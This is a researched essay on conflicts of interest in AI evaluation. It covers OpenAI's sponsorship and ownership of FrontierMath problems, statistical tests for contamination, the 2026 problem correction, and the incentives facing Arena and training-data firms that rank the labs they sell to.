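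Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, make the same point about unconscious influence, citing studies of doctors who believed that gifts did not affect them. They also searched 10,772 papers from three leading machine learning conferences between 2015 and 2019. About 15% to 20% of the purely academic papers mentioned a company in their acknowledgements, but only three of all the papers searched had a conflict of interest statement. A search for set phrases will miss some disclosures, and an acknowledgement is itself a kind of disclosure. Even so, the field rarely discussed conflicts of interest when Epoch AI began work on FrontierMath.

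The argument that readers should judge a benchmark's results rather than its funding is especially weak when the questions are private, because outsiders can't inspect the test. It is stronger when the builder publishes the questions and anyone can run them.

### How serious a conflict is

The four claims are also true of many paid professionals, including auditors, whose clients pay for the audit, so they don't show how serious a particular conflict is. Thompson and the National Academies therefore treat severity as a matter of degree and judge it by six questions, three about the likelihood of undue influence and three about the harm it could do. FrontierMath scores as follows.

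| Question | FrontierMath |
|---|---|
| How valuable is the secondary interest? | Unknown, because nobody has disclosed the payment |
| How long and close is the relationship? | Several pieces of work between 2024 and 2026 |
| How much discretion does the builder have? | A lot over the problems, little over the marking |
| How important is the primary interest? | Public knowledge of how good AI is at mathematics |
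| How far would the consequences spread? | To anyone who compares labs by their scores |
| Who can hold the builder to account? | Few outsiders, since most of the problems are private |

The answers suggest a fairly serious but ordinary commercial conflict. It could look more or less serious if the size of the payment were known, because $200,000 would matter much less than $5 million to an organisation with Epoch AI's grants.

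### Hard cases

If a benchmark's questions are held out from the lab that funds it, the lab cannot train on them, so contamination is much less likely. The conflict of interest remains, because the builder still chooses the problems and still hopes for another contract, which gives it a reason to please the lab. Contamination can also happen without a conflict of interest, since a lab may obtain the questions of a benchmark it didn't fund. The scores may then be worthless even though no payment could have biased the builder.

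Labs also build benchmarks themselves, as OpenAI did with GDPval. The code of ethics from ICAEW (2026), a British accountants' institute, lists self-interest and self-review among five threats to professional judgement. Self-review means failing to evaluate one's own earlier work properly, and a lab that tests its own models on its own benchmark faces both threats. On paper, its conflict is worse than that of any outside builder, but it is also easier to see. Readers know that OpenAI is not a neutral party when it reports a GDPval score, so they can discount the result. With a sponsored benchmark, they may assume the builder is more independent than it is. A lab's own benchmark can therefore mislead people less than one it quietly sponsors, even if it is no more accurate.

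A lab might also pay for a test of a rival's model. The lab then gains from a low score, and a builder who wants to please it has an incentive to disadvantage a company that isn't party to the contract. The same conflict arises when a lab funds any benchmark that also ranks its rivals. Readers who are wary of the sponsor's own score may not treat the other scores with the same caution. METR avoided inviting prominent comparisons between companies in its risk report, which removed one source of friction but also gave readers less to compare.

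Payment after the result is harder to classify. If the fee depends on the score, the conflict is clear, and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models for labs, refuses such work. If the parties agreed a fixed fee beforehand, it matters little when the money arrives. The difficult case is an unexpected gift or contract that follows a flattering result. It comes too late to influence the original test, but it can influence how the builder corrects, defends and repeats that test. If other builders notice the pattern, they may also hope to be paid after favourable results. Apollo Research addresses this by refusing miscellaneous grants and investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

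A lab usually wants its model to score low on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons or automating AI research, because a weak performance makes it easier to argue that release is safe. A model can score low simply because it was given too few attempts, poor instructions or too little time, and a held-out question set does not prevent this. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It published both its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how its opinion changed.

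People can use the same benchmark to promote a model or to warn about it. Some FrontierMath contributors apparently thought of it as a way to spot dangerous progress, while OpenAI used it to promote o3. Readers can't tell from the test alone whether a sponsor would prefer high or low scores, and have to ask what the lab wants to do with them.

### Do appearances matter?

Spevick suggested that academic researchers may have to turn down otherwise acceptable industry ties to avoid even the perception of a conflict. Thompson thinks this is the wrong rule. He argues that every conflict of interest is partly a matter of appearance, since outsiders can't see motives. If policies contrast "apparent" with "actual" conflicts, people conclude that the apparent ones are less serious. And if mere suspicion counts as a conflict, any badly informed critic can call proper conduct into question.

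Financial regulators use the word "appearance" but have an answer to this objection. The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, which the US stock market regulator adopted in 2000, requires auditors to be independent both in fact and in appearance. The test for appearance is what a reasonable investor who knows all the relevant facts would conclude, so suspicion alone is not enough. ICAEW's code for accountants has a similar test, based on a "reasonable and informed third party" who need not be an accountant but must know enough to weigh the matter impartially. Thompson's 2009 definition, with its "reasonably believed", is close to this, so the two camps disagree more about the word "appearance" than about the rule.

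The regulator also explains that even a correct audit does little for investors unless they trust it. The same is true of an outside benchmark. OpenAI gives trust as one reason for external testing, so if people reasonably doubt a sponsored score, the lab doesn't get everything it paid for, even if the score is accurate.

The outsider must know the facts for this test to work. In November 2024 FrontierMath did not appear to have a conflict of interest, because hardly anyone knew that OpenAI had funded it. Someone who knew about the ownership, the data access and the confidentiality clause would have trusted it less as a neutral comparison between labs, but would have had little reason to doubt that the problems were hard.

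METR uses a version of the test for staff who work on its risk assessments. METR asks whether a reasonable person outside the organisation would have "materially less trust" in the assessment if METR published the conflict in full. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, applies this question to the whole field. Investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would feel about this if the companies were BP and Shell, and argues that the structure matters regardless of anyone's intentions.

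The comparison can help insiders notice a problem they have got used to, but it isn't the full test. A reasonable outsider would also want to know that METR refuses money from labs and donations from lab employees, and how much influence a donor has over a particular assessment. Those facts might restore some trust or none. Bak-Coleman expects such replies and thinks they miss the point, because the public has to find the arrangement legitimate. But if the test is how the public feels before it hears the details, Thompson's worry about uninformed suspicion applies again.

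Barry Blackwell's comment on Harvey V. Fineberg's article about medical conflicts raises a more practical difficulty. Someone has to choose the reasonable person, and that person needs to know how much money changed hands, for what, and for how much work. For FrontierMath, nobody outside the two organisations can supply the amount, so an outsider can conclude that there was a conflict of interest but can't say with much confidence how bad it was.

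## What a sponsor can gain from owning or seeing the test

A lab that owns a benchmark, or can read it, has several ways to get a better score or make a better impression than its rivals. OpenAI verbally promised not to train on the FrontierMath problems, but this rules out only the most obvious way. OpenAI also says it did not use FrontierMath to develop o1 or o3, and no public evidence contradicts this.

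### Ways to raise the score

The crudest way for a sponsor to benefit from seeing the test is to train its model on the questions and answers so that it remembers some of them. A lab that has promised not to train on the test can't do this without breaking its promise. It is the easiest method to catch, because a model that has memorised a test does worse on new problems of the same kind.

A lab can also use the questions to choose among versions of a model, without training on the questions themselves. LessWrong commenters thought this was the main benefit of having FrontierMath. The lab can test many small models and half-trained versions and keep the changes that help, whereas a lab without the questions gets a score only when Epoch AI tests its finished model.

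This gain is partly real skill and partly luck. Suppose a lab has 20 versions of a model, each of which would solve 25% of such problems in the long run. On a set of 300 problems, each version's score will typically differ from 25% by about 2.5 percentage points. If the versions' luck is independent, the best of the 20 will score nearly 30% on average. In practice the boost would be smaller, because versions of one model tend to solve the same problems. But the lab could still announce the higher score without having trained on any of the questions.

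Knowing the test's topics and format also helps a sponsor. FrontierMath checks only a model's final answer, not the argument behind it. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the mathematician Jay Pantone judged that OpenAI's models had solved two of his problems validly, but with numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. A lab could train its models to look for such shortcuts. If it also knew the topics, it could commission practice problems in the same fields or add the relevant papers to its training data. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a relevant 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about.

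Anyone can learn the test's format, because Epoch AI publishes its instructions to the models and a dozen sample problems. OpenAI was the only lab that could read most of the remaining problems. A promise not to train on the test may not cover practice material that resembles it, depending on the wording, and a verbal promise has no agreed wording. McAleese's denial covered such material, but only for o1 and o3.

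### Ways to make a better impression

A sponsor may be able to influence how hard the test is. Someone who advised on the pilot of FrontierMath wrote on LessWrong that their main recommendation was to use research-level problems, because the project had been focusing on olympiad-level ones. OpenAI's experts also contributed to the project, but their advice is not public. The mix of easy and hard problems has a large effect on a score. A model that solves half of the easy problems and a tenth of the hard ones gets 40% on a test that is three-quarters easy, and 20% on a test that is three-quarters hard.

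An owner can also keep the questions from its rivals. Google and Anthropic cannot get the OpenAI-owned problems without OpenAI's permission, even if they are willing to pay, so they can't use them to guide development. Secrecy can make the scores of other companies' models less precise. For data security, Epoch AI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through an outside hosting company. Because of a very high rate of technical errors, it had to score the model on a random 100 of the 290 private problems, which makes the margin of error about 1.7 times as wide. Epoch AI would probably have taken this precaution with any private test, whoever had paid for it.

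Having the problems also let OpenAI test o3 itself and announce the result before anyone outside could check it. It did so during a 12-day series of product announcements, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Labs can influence when results on other benchmarks appear by granting or refusing early access to their models, but a lab without the questions needs the builder's cooperation to get a score.

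The lab also chooses which scores to put first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the model's launch in September 2026, gives the model's 98% score on FrontierMath Tier 4 near the top. A table further down shows Astra scoring 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%. The footnotes cover matters such as time limits and test settings, but they don't mention that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns problems in it.

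A promise not to train on the test doesn't prevent any of these, or the use of the test to choose between versions of a model. To rule them out, a contract would have to limit who can run the test and when, and leave the choice of problems to the builder.

### Why o3's score fell from 25% to 10%

For almost four months, the only FrontierMath results for o3 were OpenAI's own, including the 25.2% it announced in December 2024. On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI published its own test of the released o3, which scored about 10%, BusinessGhana reported. The two tests had 180 and 290 problems, so chance cannot explain the 15-point difference. OpenAI and Epoch AI gave several other explanations.

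OpenAI had changed o3 before releasing it. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released version for speed, cost and everyday use, according to Candid.Technology. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark and had tested an early o3, agreed that the public model was different and added that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested.

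The test conditions had probably changed too. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power for each problem, or a better scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI analysis in which changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on a coding benchmark by up to 11 points and another model's by up to 15. Epoch AI's own token limit was also tight in April 2025, and that November it raised the limit per problem tenfold because models kept running out.

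The last explanation was that the two organisations had used different sets of problems, OpenAI an early set of 180 and Epoch AI a later one of 290. This can't fully explain the difference in scores if the later set includes the earlier one. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 solutions, so o3 would still score 15.5% on the 290 even if it failed all the new problems. The figure drops to 12% if those 45 included all ten problems that Epoch AI has since published and no longer counts, but that would be a remarkable coincidence.

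In December, OpenAI published a lower figure for o3 alongside the 25%. The lower figure matches Epoch AI's result, so OpenAI probably didn't make up its scores. But it promoted the higher figure, which came from a version of the model and a test setup that customers never got. Other labs could do the same with public benchmarks, but outsiders can rerun those on whatever model they have.

The released model's score is also mild evidence against contamination. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems by then, and a model trained on them should have scored far above 10%. The score is weaker evidence about the December version, which was a different model.

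The higher number still influenced people who knew the test well, including Glazer, FrontierMath's lead mathematician. He had concluded from the 25% that o3 would "crush" the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post from early 2025. The post says a smaller model, o3-mini, scored 20% on FrontierMath with eight tries at each problem and 32% with a tool for running code, but fell far short of that standard at the olympiad. The percentage alone doesn't show how many tries or which tools produced it.

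### How large an advantage a held-out set can detect

Epoch AI's main safeguard is to withhold some problems from OpenAI. If OpenAI's models do much better on the problems the company has than on the rest, its access has probably helped them. But the gap has to be larger than luck could plausibly explain.

Take the plan of January 2025, with 250 problems that OpenAI had in full and 50 held out, and a model that truly solves 25% of both. Statisticians measure the typical size of a chance gap by its standard error:

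standard error = √( p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p is the true score, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. This gives a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) = √0.0045, or about 6.7 percentage points. At the usual 95% level, a gap is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 13 points.

A real advantage of 13 points would pass this test only about half the time, because luck can shrink a gap as well as widen it. The advantage would have to be about 19 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In the controlled experiment on contamination described earlier, three full repetitions of the tests raised a small model's average score by about 11 points. A held-out set of 50 would probably miss an effect of that size, and would almost always miss the boost of 5 points or less that a lab could get by picking its luckiest version.

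An advantage would be much harder to detect on Tier 4, which has only 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 20 that it could not. With the same true score of 25%, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/28 + 1/20)), or 12.7 points, so the gap between the two sets has to reach about 25 points to be statistically significant. A model that solved 10 of the 28 problems and 2 of the 20 would barely reach that threshold.

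Holding out more problems would have helped Epoch AI only a little. Splitting the 300 problems evenly lowers the smallest detectable advantage from 13 points to 10. Detecting a smaller one would take a bigger benchmark or several test runs, and repeated runs reduce the luck in a model's answers but not the luck in which problems fall into which group.

### What Epoch AI found

Epoch AI has published this comparison for three OpenAI models. The table gives each result and the gap it would need to be significant by the formula above. The solution counts for GPT-5.4 Pro are calculated from the percentages Epoch AI reported.

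| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not | Gap | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, two runs combined | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −14 points | 21 points |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 points | 27 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −30 points | 28 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | +10 points | 15 points |

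On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen, which is the opposite of what an unfair advantage would produce. After the GPT-5.2 Pro result, Epoch AI concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no evidence that the model had been tuned to the problems OpenAI had.

The formula puts two of these gaps just past the significance threshold, but it is unreliable for such small groups. An exact calculation gives about a 3% chance that luck alone would produce a gap as unlikely as GPT-5.2 Pro's, and about 7% for GPT-5.4 Pro's. So Epoch AI was right that the GPT-5.4 Pro gap was not significant. The GPT-5.2 Pro gap was significant, but access to the problems is very unlikely to have made the model worse at them. The gap probably arose because the 20 held-out problems are easier or fewer of them had mistakes. The three results are also weaker evidence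 than three independent tests would be, because newer models mostly solve the same problems as older ones, plus a few more.

If the held-out problems are easier, they could hide a real advantage from access. For example, if a model without access would score 30 points higher on the held-out problems, a model that gained 15 points from access on the other 28 would still score higher on the held-out problems and appear to have gained nothing. Splitting a rival's score in the same way would test this. If Google's or Anthropic's models showed the same gap in favour of the held-out problems, OpenAI's access probably made no difference. Epoch AI has the data, since it ran rival models on the same 48 problems, but in its posts on these results it split only the OpenAI models' scores.

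The result for Tiers 1–3 goes the other way and is the only one that suggests an advantage, but it could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 25-point advantage for OpenAI's models to a 4-point disadvantage. The comparison also would not show any gain from studying the questions, which Romer suggested was possible, because OpenAI had the questions for all 290 private problems and lacked only the solutions to 53. Such a gain would have raised its models' scores on both groups.

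Holding back the questions as well, as Epoch AI did for 20 Tier 4 problems, solves this only until Epoch AI tests an OpenAI model, because it then has to send the questions through OpenAI's servers. For GPT-5.2 Pro, it entered them on the ChatGPT website. OpenAI may delete such data or bar its researchers from it, and LessWrong users disagreed about how likely any lab is to retrieve test questions from its logs. But Epoch AI's precautions with DeepSeek show that it takes the risk seriously for at least one company. Other labs also receive the questions when Epoch AI tests their models on their own servers, so some rivals could in principle gain part of OpenAI's access, though not the solutions.

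By September 2026 the comparison was barely useful for Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems left after a correction, so it missed at most one held-out problem. Because that total must include the held-out problems, either Epoch AI ran the test or OpenAI had received those problems by then. Claude Fable 5, whose maker had none of the solutions, scored 87.8%, or 36 of 41.

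### The June 2026 correction

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, and that people would check them before it released new scores. The final share was 42% of the original 350 problems. In the version released on 12 June, Epoch AI had corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. Earlier human reviews had suggested an error rate of about one in 20, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied.

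Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose for all models after the correction and the rankings stayed similar. OpenAI had reported 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro on Tiers 1–3 in April, and a secondary leaderboard quoted by Digital Applied put the same model at 87.7% after the correction. On Tier 4, GPT-5.5 rose from about 35% to 72.5%.

Of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, 128 were faulty. A model that answered everything correctly might therefore have scored only 57%, because many of its correct answers would have been marked wrong. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4%, about nine-tenths of that. So by April 2026 the best models were near the limit of what Tiers 1–3 could measure, while the published scores made it look as if they could solve only half the problems.

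The correction also works as a test for memorisation. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5 on the solutions it owned, the model would have learned the faulty answers and lost points when Epoch AI changed them. Instead, its scores rose by more than 35 points. This is better evidence than the held-out comparison, because it draws on over a hundred problems and doesn't depend on two groups of problems being equally hard. Some of the corrections may have changed only a problem's wording and not its answer, which weakens this evidence a little. The rise also doesn't show whether OpenAI used the problems to choose between versions of the model.

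A sponsor could influence which mistakes the builder corrects. A lab with the answer key can find where its model disagrees with the key and report those cases. Even if every mistake it reports is genuine, the builder would fix the mistakes that hurt the sponsor's model and overlook those that hurt only its rivals.

Something similar happened on a small scale in January 2026, with no sign of pressure from OpenAI. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI found mistakes in two Tier 4 problems. Only OpenAI's models gained from the corrections, five versions on one problem and two on the other. Epoch AI handled the corrections fairly. It re-graded the earlier answers to one problem and, for the other, re-ran every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. But it found the mistakes because it was looking closely at an OpenAI model's answers.

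The June results give no sign that the correction favoured OpenAI. The new leader was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 88% on Tier 4 against about 75% for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.5 gained more from the correction than Google's "AI co-mathematician", which rose from 48% to about 76%. But the two gains aren't comparable, because Google's system had run without the usual limits on computing power in the earlier test. With a set of 41 problems, each score is also uncertain by about 7 points.

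OpenAI is listed as Epoch AI's client for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026. This is presumably the audit that led to the new version, although Epoch AI did not mention OpenAI's role when it announced the correction or in the changelog. OpenAI had a good reason to pay for the audit, because it owned most of the problems and a test with a hidden ceiling of 57% was no longer much use for measuring its progress. But because the contract restricts who may see the problems, few people outside the two organisations could have audited them.

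The changelog gives only totals, so outsiders can't tell who reported each error, who decided to remove seven Tier 4 problems and repair twelve, or whether mistakes were more common among the problems OpenAI had access to. Without revealing any of the mathematics, Epoch AI could list for each numbered problem whether OpenAI had access, who reported any error, what Epoch AI did about it and which models' results changed.

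## Leaderboards and data firms whose customers are the labs they rank

OpenAI gained rights over a particular test when it commissioned FrontierMath. A lab can also be a regular customer of the company that ranks it, without owning any test. The best-known example is Arena, which ranks AI models by users' votes and sells evaluation services to many of the labs behind those models. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it was called LMArena in 2025.

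### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or calls a tie. The names appear after the vote. According to its *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. The chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their ratings, R:

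P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means A wins about 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points means about 53%. Beating a strong opponent raises a model's rating more than beating a weak one. Not every pair of models has to be matched, but the ratings are only reliable if the matches are an unbiased sample.

Arena has no answer key to leak, and its users keep writing new questions, but a lab can still learn what sort of answer its voters like. Labs have good reason to try, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

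### How Arena earns its money

Arena's first donors were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the computing company Together and Google's data science platform Kaggle (SiliconANGLE, 2025). When the founders turned the project into a company in April 2025, they promised that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider". They were already considering charging providers for evaluations, according to Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. Verdict reported that they raised $100 million a month later, at a valuation of $600 million.

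LMArena launched its paid service in September 2025, offering labs and other companies detailed evaluations based on users' feedback, samples of that feedback, and guaranteed delivery times. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs it works with. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports in *$100M in eight months* that annualised revenue passed $30 million in December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026. At the June rate, the company earns about as much in six months as the total of all gifts Epoch AI has listed since 2022.

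Arena charges customers for what they use. Its growth therefore depends on how actively labs test and release models, according to Sacra, a market research firm.

Arena also shares investors with the labs. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led a $200 million round in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025. A fund with shares in both a lab and Arena gains if the lab ranks well, but loses if people stop trusting the ranking. There is no public evidence that an investor has interfered.

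Arena promises to evaluate all publicly released models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest" and to give unreleased models no preferential treatment. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* argues that the company must keep these promises because its customers are paying for a ranking that people believe is hard to buy. That is a good reason to think Arena doesn't sell leaderboard points.

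A lab could still improve its ranking by paying, without anyone breaking the rule. The service gives the lab more feedback from the community whose votes decide the ranking, and the lab can use that feedback to train or choose a model those voters like. Arena also limits private tests to what its system can handle, and its published policy doesn't specify whether paying customers get more of that capacity.

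### The dispute over private testing

The strongest evidence that extra access helps a lab comes from before the paid service existed. Labs could already submit unreleased models under codenames, see the results privately and publish only the score of the version they released. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this practice using data on 2 million battles (Arena's term for paired comparisons) across 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private tests, they also collected about 5,800 battles from the site, including the models' replies about their identity.

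"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, reports that Meta had 27 private variants on the leaderboard in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had ten. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for tasks with images. The start-up Reka had one, and university labs had none.

Several of the study's authors had a conflict of interest too. They work at Cohere, an AI lab that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed Cohere's model less often than those of bigger rivals. They disclosed the conflict prominently, and LMArena did not dispute the count of Meta's variants in its published reply.

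#### How much private testing helps

On Arena, as on FrontierMath, picking the best of many variants raises a score partly through luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a lab that can choose which copy to publish can use that noise to get a higher score.

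The two sides disagreed more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a lab that tests many variants of differing quality. Their paper puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena correctly replied that the simulation depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

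That estimate is plausible if the variants differ only by luck. After 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of roughly 6 points. The best of 50 equally good variants will typically score a little over two standard errors above the average, or about 14 points. The same calculation gives about 22 points for 27 variants with 1,000 votes each, which is Arena's minimum for publishing a score. LMArena added that this bias disappears as new users vote on the released model.

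But new votes after release remove only the luck in a variant's score. Variants also differ in how much voters like them, and a lab keeps that advantage. Singh and colleagues compared two versions of a larger Cohere model that had both been candidates for release. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, although some of this gap could be noise.

LMArena thinks a good benchmark should help labs find their best model. This is a fair defence if Arena's voters want the same things as the model's users. Otherwise, the lab is choosing the variant that suits the leaderboard. Either way, a lab that tries 27 variants has an advantage over an equally capable lab that tries one.

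#### Who gets access, and to how much data

Singh and colleagues wrote that an unstated policy allowed a few preferred providers to test models privately. LMArena answered that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It said it had run nine pre-release tests for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI, but some of the nine were the study's own experiments. LMArena also promised to "explicitly state" that labs may test several variants, so the published rules had presumably not made this clear.

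Labs that serve their own models also receive the questions that users ask those models. The study estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. LMArena objected that open models had 40.9%, not 8.8%, but the study's two open groups add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

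The main disagreement is about whether LMArena divides its battles fairly among labs. Models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while Reka's appeared in at most 3.3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because users prefer this.

Singh and colleagues trained copies of a model with different shares of Arena data. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with a 70% share, a relative gain of 112%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and is judged by an AI model, so the result doesn't show a 112% gain on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues reply in effect that ArenaHard results correlate very closely with Arena's. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-style questions,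 but the size of the gain among human voters is uncertain.

The study also found that LMArena had effectively retired 205 of the 243 public models without notice, while its official list of retired models had 47. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.

### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta promoted Llama 4 with the Arena score of an "experimental" version, which had ranked second but was not the version people could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this model to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd.

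Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (quoted in Branford and Kraft, *The Benchmark Trap*, 2026).

The episode shows how far a model can rise when it is tuned for the voters. The fall of thirty places is much too large to come from luck in choosing among equally good variants. The episode doesn't show that Meta influenced LMArena, which had no paid service yet and publicly criticised Meta.

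Arena has since changed some of its rules. LMArena's September policy (2025) states that labs may test several variants, and Arena now marks an anonymously tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows a lab to list a score shortly before release only if the lab confirms in writing that the released model will be identical. Arena removes the score if the models differ. It also keeps a public list of retired models.

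Arena did not adopt two of the study's main recommendations, which were to publish every private result and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. Under the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a lab can withdraw an unreleased model during testing, but nobody can stop the test of a released one. Up to 80% of battles may include an unreleased model. Arena fixed the problem that had embarrassed it in the Llama 4 case, but it still allows the private testing that gives frequent testers an advantage. Those labs now pay for much of Arena's work, which is an obvious reason for suspicion, but Arena allowed this testing before they began paying.

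### Companies that sell training data and rank models

Arena's chief executive says the company competes "for the same dollar" as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which supply people to write and grade the examples that models learn from. These data companies also publish benchmarks. Scale AI runs a set of leaderboards called SEAL, with private questions and its own expert graders, and it helped build Humanity's Last Exam.

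Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, argue that a company that sells training data to a lab and also evaluates its models has an incentive to design tests around that lab's strengths. It could also give the lab an unfair advantage unintentionally, because the questions it sells for training may resemble the ones in its tests, or because the same people may write the training examples and later grade the models. Graders may then prefer answers that resemble their own.

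The researchers tested the last possibility with a simulation. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for the staff of two rival data companies. Each answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a small model on each set of answers. The two copies then responded to 805 new questions, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both judged the responses.

| Judge | Preferred the copy trained by GPT-4o | Preferred the copy trained by Claude |
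|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

The copy trained by GPT-4o did much better when GPT-4o was the judge. Changing the judge moved its simulated rating by 44 points, which would be a large difference on Arena. Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, and suggest that the difference may reflect how the two models judge. But both figures come from the same 93 votes, divided by different totals, so they can't show that one judge is more biased than the other. Claude may have favoured its own style, or GPT-4o may have favoured its own enough to hide that Claude's copy was better.

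The simulation supports the claim that a shared source of training data and grading can bias a ranking. It probably exaggerates the effect for a real company, because a single AI model did all the writing and judging for each side, whereas human workers have more varied tastes. The simulated companies had no customers to please, so the simulation doesn't test the claim about money, which rests on reasoning about incentives. Bansal and Maini say they don't see the effect in the current SEAL rankings.

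One proposal is for evaluators to publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" declaring their financial relationships with the developers they rank. Evaluators would also separate the staff who sell training data from those who run the tests, as financial firms separate divisions whose interests conflict.

Separating the teams would make it harder to share questions and graders, but the company would still depend on the same customers. Separation would do even less about conflicts of interest that come from ownership. Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI in 2025, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. Meta's stake covers both teams, so Scale now publishes tests that rank a major shareholder's rivals.

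Public information about these businesses is limited. Scale AI displayed OpenAI and Cohere as customers, but their names alone don't show what they bought or how much they paid. Mercor's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web. Design Arena is a smaller rival of Arena that also ranks models by users' votes. Sacra estimates its revenue at $60 million a year, mostly from a few frontier labs that pay for private evaluations, data on users' preferences and benchmarking on launch day. A company with a few large customers has more to lose from offending one of them than a company with many small ones, so the number of customers matters as well as total revenue.

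### Selling services compared with taking a commission

A lab has more control over a test it commissions than over a leaderboard whose operator it pays. There is no evidence that Arena's customers have rights like OpenAI's over FrontierMath. They can't see users' questions in advance or stop a rival from taking part.

Selling services to labs gives them a different kind of influence, because the payments are ongoing and the labs can stop them at any time. The operator has to consider its customers whenever it decides how many private tests to allow, how often to show each model or how to calculate a score. In 2026 Arena changed one of its measures for AI agents, and many models moved as a result. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) addressed the explanation to "the community and our customers". Publishing the change was good practice, but Arena's customers were among those who gained or lost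 from the new measure.

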